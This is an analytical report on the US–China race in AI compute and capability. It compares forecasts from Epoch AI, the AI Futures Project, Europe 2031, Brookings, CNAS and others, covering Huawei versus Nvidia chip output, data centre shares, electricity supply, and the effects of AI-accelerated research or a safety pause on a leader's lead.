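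Cheaper models could offset part of this. UK AISI calculated that, at list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 on tasks that both always solved. But list prices reflect companies' profit margins as much as the compute their models use, and DeepSeek's model could not do the hardest tasks.

### How long a company keeps the best model

Among American companies, differences in compute are too small to keep anyone ahead for long. OpenAI's spending on compute in 2026 was about 1.7 times Anthropic's. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that lead equals about two and a half months of growth. Leading developers release new models every few months, so the top position may often depend on who released a model most recently.

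No company seems to have had the best model for all of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena in March. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first on ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, though Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that Astra did not lead in software engineering. In November Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index. These rankings measure different things, so they can't show exactly when the lead changed.

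A follower can lose its place even faster. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, as newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI came out (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

Some changes in which model ranks first may be only measurement error. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, an ECI score of 152, with a likely range from 149 to 157. If a rival scored two points higher or lower, their true order might be the reverse. The gap between the United States and China was clearer. DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, scored 145, and the top of its range, 147, was below the bottom of GPT-5.2 Pro's. On Arena, by contrast, American and Chinese models have alternated in first place several times since early 2025, which probably reflects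 how close the votes are more than who could build the more capable model.

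## Forecasts of future shares and the assumptions behind them

China's disadvantage in compute may amount to about a year of progress, and how long it lasts depends on who gets the chips that are made over the next decade. One forecast is that Huawei will make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, and another is that China will lead the United States in technology by 2036. Both could come true because they are about different things, but each depends heavily on one or two assumptions.

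### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The most detailed forecast is a 2026 study by Epoch AI, which uses Huawei as a proxy for China's progress in making its own AI chips. It multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their average performance. It forecasts that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. Huawei's average chip is equivalent to 0.6 of an H100 and Nvidia's to 3.9, so Nvidia's is about 6.6 times as powerful. Nvidia's output would therefore total 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's 880,000, a lead ratio of 26.

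Even Huawei's 4% depends on foreign memory that is running out. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of them in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. The table shows how far behind Huawei would be with only Chinese-made memory.

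| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power (the two multiplied) | about 200× | about 100× |

Memory is the main problem in 2026. By 2028 the Chinese manufacturer CXMT should use about 20 times as many silicon wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips will also have improved, partly because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC. Each gigabyte of memory will therefore support far more computing in an Nvidia chip than in a Huawei one. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

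That 1% is probably too low as a prediction. It leaves out chips with slower, ordinary memory, which make up half of Huawei's chips in 2026 and over 40% of their combined computing power. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but plans can change in a shortage. The figure also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, whose output could equal roughly half of Huawei's under Epoch AI's assumptions about who gets the memory. Smuggled memory could add more, but even ten times as much of it as domestic memory would raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

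But Nvidia is not the only American supplier, and including Google's TPUs would widen the gap. None of these corrections seems large enough to bring China close to parity by 2028.

### Whether China could recover in the 2030s

If the hundredfold gap kept halving every two years, as it does between 2026 and 2028, Huawei would catch up with Nvidia in about 2041. But China's memory production could grow much faster than this trend implies. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least twelve times its domestic output in 2028.

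Epoch AI compares this with Nvidia's output in 2028 and finds that Nvidia would still be about seven times ahead even if it had stopped growing. If Nvidia instead kept doubling its output every year, it would produce 22 to 33 times as much as Huawei in 2030, down from 100 times as much two years earlier. If the ratio continued to fall at that pace, Huawei would reach parity between 2034 and 2036. This is a stronger case for China than the 1% figure suggests, though it requires several more years of exceptional growth after 2030.

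China would probably also need better lithography machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese ones before 2030. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites the bank's own analysts, who think no Chinese manufacturer will threaten ASML's business for at least a decade. However, a machine too slow and unreliable to sell abroad could still be useful to SMIC, especially if the Chinese government paid the extra cost. The controls may therefore stop holding China back before ASML faces a serious competitor.

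Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first and plans to use it in AI chips from 2030.

Stacking is harder with large chips because they are much more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of the phone chips from a process are good, only 12% of chips the size of a large AI chip would be. If a stack needs two good layers, about half of the phone stacks would work and only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei could use smaller pieces, but Nvidia will probably be stacking denser circuits by 2028.

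### How much compute one project can use

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which China remains three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and expected these shares to hold until 2027. A fivefold lead in compute might seem to imply that China's models would lag further behind.

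No developer can use all of its country's chips. By the group's estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon has 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The American project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the US has five times as much as China. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that puts the Chinese project two or three months behind.

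Later data suggest that this forecast was too favourable to China. China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and the American share of new compute has risen instead of staying level. There is also little sign that Chinese companies are pooling their resources. ByteDance and Alibaba applied separately to put chips in their own data centres abroad, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still develop competing models.

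But China could change this faster by pooling the compute it already has than by building an industry. If it pooled two-thirds of its 9% of the world's compute, the resulting project would have 6%, compared with the 11% that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's lead ratio over its largest Chinese rival would then be less than 2. The pooled project would be weaker than this implies, because its chips would be of different makes and spread over many sites. The government would also have to take the chips from companies that use them to earn money.

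The AI Futures Project also doubts that China's supply of engineers could make up for its shortage of chips. In its model, multiplying the number of excellent researchers by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25-fold, because there is not enough compute to test all their ideas. It concludes that having two to four times as much talent would hardly matter.

That conclusion doesn't follow from those numbers. If speed rises as a fixed power of the amount of talent, the power is ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47, and four times as much talent would nearly double the speed. The argument is stronger for China's actual lead. China had about 1.2 times as many NeurIPS authors as the United States in 2025, which would raise speed by only about 9%.

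### National shares to 2031

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 to support a scenario about Europe's future in AI, is one of the few forecasts that cover every region. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. China's share would rise from about 11% to 15%. The United States would end with slightly under 70%, Europe with about 5%, and the rest of the world with 11%.

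For China's share to rise from 11% to 15% in five years, the ratio of its compute to the rest of the world's would have to increase by 43%, from 11/89 to 15/85, or about 7% a year. China's capacity would grow by 76% a year and everyone else's by 64%, and China would have to receive about 15% of all the capacity added.

A difference of 7% a year is small compared with the uncertainty about either growth rate. If China's capacity grew 7% a year more slowly than the others' instead of faster, China would end with 8% of the world's capacity. Even on the original forecast, the United States would have about 4.6 times China's capacity in 2031. If China kept gaining on the United States by 7% a year, it would not catch up until the early 2050s.

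The choice of unit matters even more. Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts and acknowledges that this overstates China's share of computing power, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. In H100-equivalents, China's present share is about 5%. If the efficiency gap between Chinese and American chips stayed the same, a rise from 11% to 15% in gigawatts would be a rise from 5% to 7% in computing power. But Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If Huawei can't match that improvement, China's share could shrink in H100-equivalents even as it grows in gigawatts.

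The 15% is also an assumption that Europe 2031 took from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, so the two groups' forecasts for China are not independent.

A less noticeable part of the forecast, slower growth in the world's stock of AI compute, may matter more for how leads erode. Europe 2031 forecasts that the stock will grow only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, down from about 2.2-fold, mainly because ASML and its suppliers can make only so many lithography machines. At that rate, chips added during a year would make up just a fifth of the stock at the end of the year. Countries' shares would then change slowly, and catching up would be much harder than it is today.

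The United States could also lose share to its allies. In an alternative scenario, Europe triples its share to 15%, and about nine of the extra ten percentage points come from the United States. China loses only 1.5 points because it relies less on American chips, and other countries lose a little.

### Electricity and the speed of building

China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice the United States' 4,670. JPMorganChase cites a forecast that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity by 2030, nearly six times as much as the United States.

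Ample power does little for China while it is short of chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think China already has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. A 2025 estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres were idle supports this view, although it covers data centres of all kinds, not just those used for AI. Cheap power does let China run inefficient chips at a tolerable cost.

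A better argument for China is that the United States might not have enough electricity. The American share, slightly under 70% of 370 gigawatts, is about 255 gigawatts. Running that capacity all year would take about 2,200 terawatt-hours, nearly half of what the United States generated in 2025. China's 15% share would take less than 5% of what China generated that year. If American companies could not get that much power at home, they would have to buy fewer chips or install them abroad.

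Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how attractive ten countries are as sites for a 100-megawatt AI data centre. China is not among them, so the model cannot predict its share, but it shows how vulnerable America's position as a host might be. Of the factors they considered, delay costs the most. Opening a year late reduces an American data centre's $10 billion lifetime value by about $540 million, compared with about $440 million for a doubling of the electricity price. The United States takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany.

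The United States ranks second in the model, behind the Emirates. It would drop to fifth if American projects took a year longer, and rise to first if they were nine months faster. The differences between countries are smaller than these changes in rank suggest. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is worth only 3.5% of a data centre's value, less than a 5% rise in revenue would add.

Moving data centres abroad would also reduce America's share of sites much more than its companies' share of ownership. American developers could keep their lead over Chinese ones by renting or building in Canada or the Emirates. But the American government would lose some control, because the host country could tax, regulate or shut down the data centres.

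### Extrapolating rates of progress

Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) makes the opposite case from Epoch AI's. Its author, an engineering professor, points out that in 2017 nobody was measuring the American lead over China in months. If both countries keep developing at their current rates, he expects that by 2036 the United States will be trying to prove itself China's equal.

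The article does not measure those rates, and a follower's past progress is a poor guide to what will happen once it catches up. China has gained partly by learning from American models and methods, and has less to learn as the gap closes. Part of the change since 2017 may also come from measuring the gap as a time lag. A tenfold disadvantage in effective compute is a lag of 25 months if effective compute grows threefold a year, but only 11 months if it grows 13-fold. The lag can therefore fall from years to months even if the follower's relative position does not improve.

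The author is more convincing about talent. He says that he and colleagues elsewhere receive far fewer enquiries from foreign students than they used to. This is anecdotal, but it fits the fall in America's share of researchers who trained in other countries.

CNAS (2025) expected the gap in AI capability to widen instead. A country with more compute can train better models and run more experiments, which helps it discover methods that strengthen its lead. The forecast assumes that export controls hold and technical trends continue. America's rising share of new compute supports it so far, but Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year behind rather than falling further back.

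### If AI speeds up AI research

All these forecasts could be badly wrong if AI systems start doing much of the research themselves. Growth might then speed up as models improve, and the ratio between the leader and a follower would rise even if the time lag between them stayed constant. With a six-month lag, the ratio is the square root of the leader's yearly growth factor, so it is 2 if the leader grows fourfold a year and 10 if it grows a hundredfold.

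The table gives a more extreme example with invented numbers. The follower is always 12 months behind the leader on the same growth path, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Months elapsed | Leader | Follower | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10.5 | 16 | 1.78 | 9 |

The leader's size relative to the follower's more than quadruples in under a year, even though the follower makes no mistakes and keeps growing faster. If whole economies grew this way, one country could produce more than all the others combined. This growth can't continue for long, because the formula makes the leader infinitely large after 12 months.

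A milder version of Gan's scenario measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to get from 0 to 0.5 and 18 months to reach 1. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would start 0.06 points behind and be more than 0.5 points behind when the leader reached 1.

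Spillovers might prevent this. In the earlier example of borrowing, the lead ratio settled at 2 when the leader's technology improved by 3% a year. If AI raised only the leader's rate tenfold, to 30%, the ratio would settle at 15.5. But if AI also made the follower's research and copying ten times as fast, the ratio would stay at 2.

The outcome therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as invention. It could if developers keep releasing models that rivals can learn from and AI helps rivals learn from them. But if the leader keeps its best models for its own research, copying might not speed up as much, because rivals would struggle to distil models they can't access.

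A second objection is that physical limits would slow the leader down. In the AI Futures Project's own model, a shortage of compute for experiments holds back even a huge research workforce. Chip factories, power stations and lithography machines also take years to build, however good the software becomes. But these limits would not necessarily help the follower. If compute for experiments became the main constraint on research, America's lead in chips would matter more than it does now.

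The starting date also matters, because acceleration would magnify whatever lead existed when it began. The AI Futures Project expected acceleration to begin in 2027 or 2028, when China would still be short of good chips. The group thought China might be making significant numbers of good chips itself by the early 2030s if American controls remained weak, and accepted that China would be in a strong position if acceleration began that late.

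### What a pause would cost the leader

Some people want the leading developers to pause work on improving their models so that safety research can catch up. During a pause, the leader would lose ground to any follower that kept going. The table starts with the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's scenario and shows how it changes under other assumptions.

| Follower, initially six months behind | Time to catch a halted leader |
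|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its progress from the leader | 12.0 months |
| Gets 61%, and does more research itself | 9.1 months |
| Gets 41%, and does still more itself | 7.6 months |
| Gets nothing from the leader, but keeps pace by itself | 6.0 months |
| Gets nothing, but has as much research capacity as the leader | 4.4 months |
| Learns from the leader half as fast, with no extra research | 14.9 months |

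The last row seems to contradict the ones above it because its assumptions differ. In the second, third and fourth rows, the follower makes up for learning less by doing more research of its own, so it starts at the same speed as in the first row and slows down less as the gap closes. In the last row, nothing replaces the lost learning, so the follower is slower from the start. Measures against distillation would therefore give the leader more time to pause only if the follower could not respond with better research. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, would also lengthen the catch-up time, to 13.5 months.

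If the leader pauses, its lead shrinks fastest at first. In the simplest version of the model, a six-month pause removes about 70% of the capability gap, and the follower needs another six months to close the rest.

Slowing down could set the leader back far less than stopping. In Gan's scenario, the leader normally spends half of its compute on making its models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.9% and still stay ahead, though with a much smaller lead. If it spent only 0.5% on capability and a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

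Being overtaken need not be permanent either. If the leader paused for 36 months and the follower did not, the follower would pass it but would then have nobody to copy. The leader would restart and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 40. This result assumes that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when both have equally capable models. A country with China's researchers might do much better, and nobody has measured the actual figure. The follower could also do lasting harm with a temporary lead if it used that lead for military purposes.

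### The assumption behind each forecast

| Forecast | Method | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips made × performance | Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia in 2028 | Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | National shares and the largest project in each country | China three to six months behind through 2028 | China pools most of its compute |
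| Europe 2031, 2026 | Planned data centres and supply limits | China at 15% in 2031, the United States just under 70% | China grows 7% a year faster, measured in gigawatts |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 2026 | Value of a data centre in ten countries | The United States second, or fifth after a one-year delay | Time needed to get power |
| Brookings, 2026 | Extrapolation without a numerical model | China ahead by 2036 | Current rates of progress continue after China catches up |
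| CNAS, 2025 | Argument from compute that reinforces itself | A widening American lead in capability | Export controls hold |
| Gan, 2026 | Model of research and spillovers | 12 months to catch a halted leader | Four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader |
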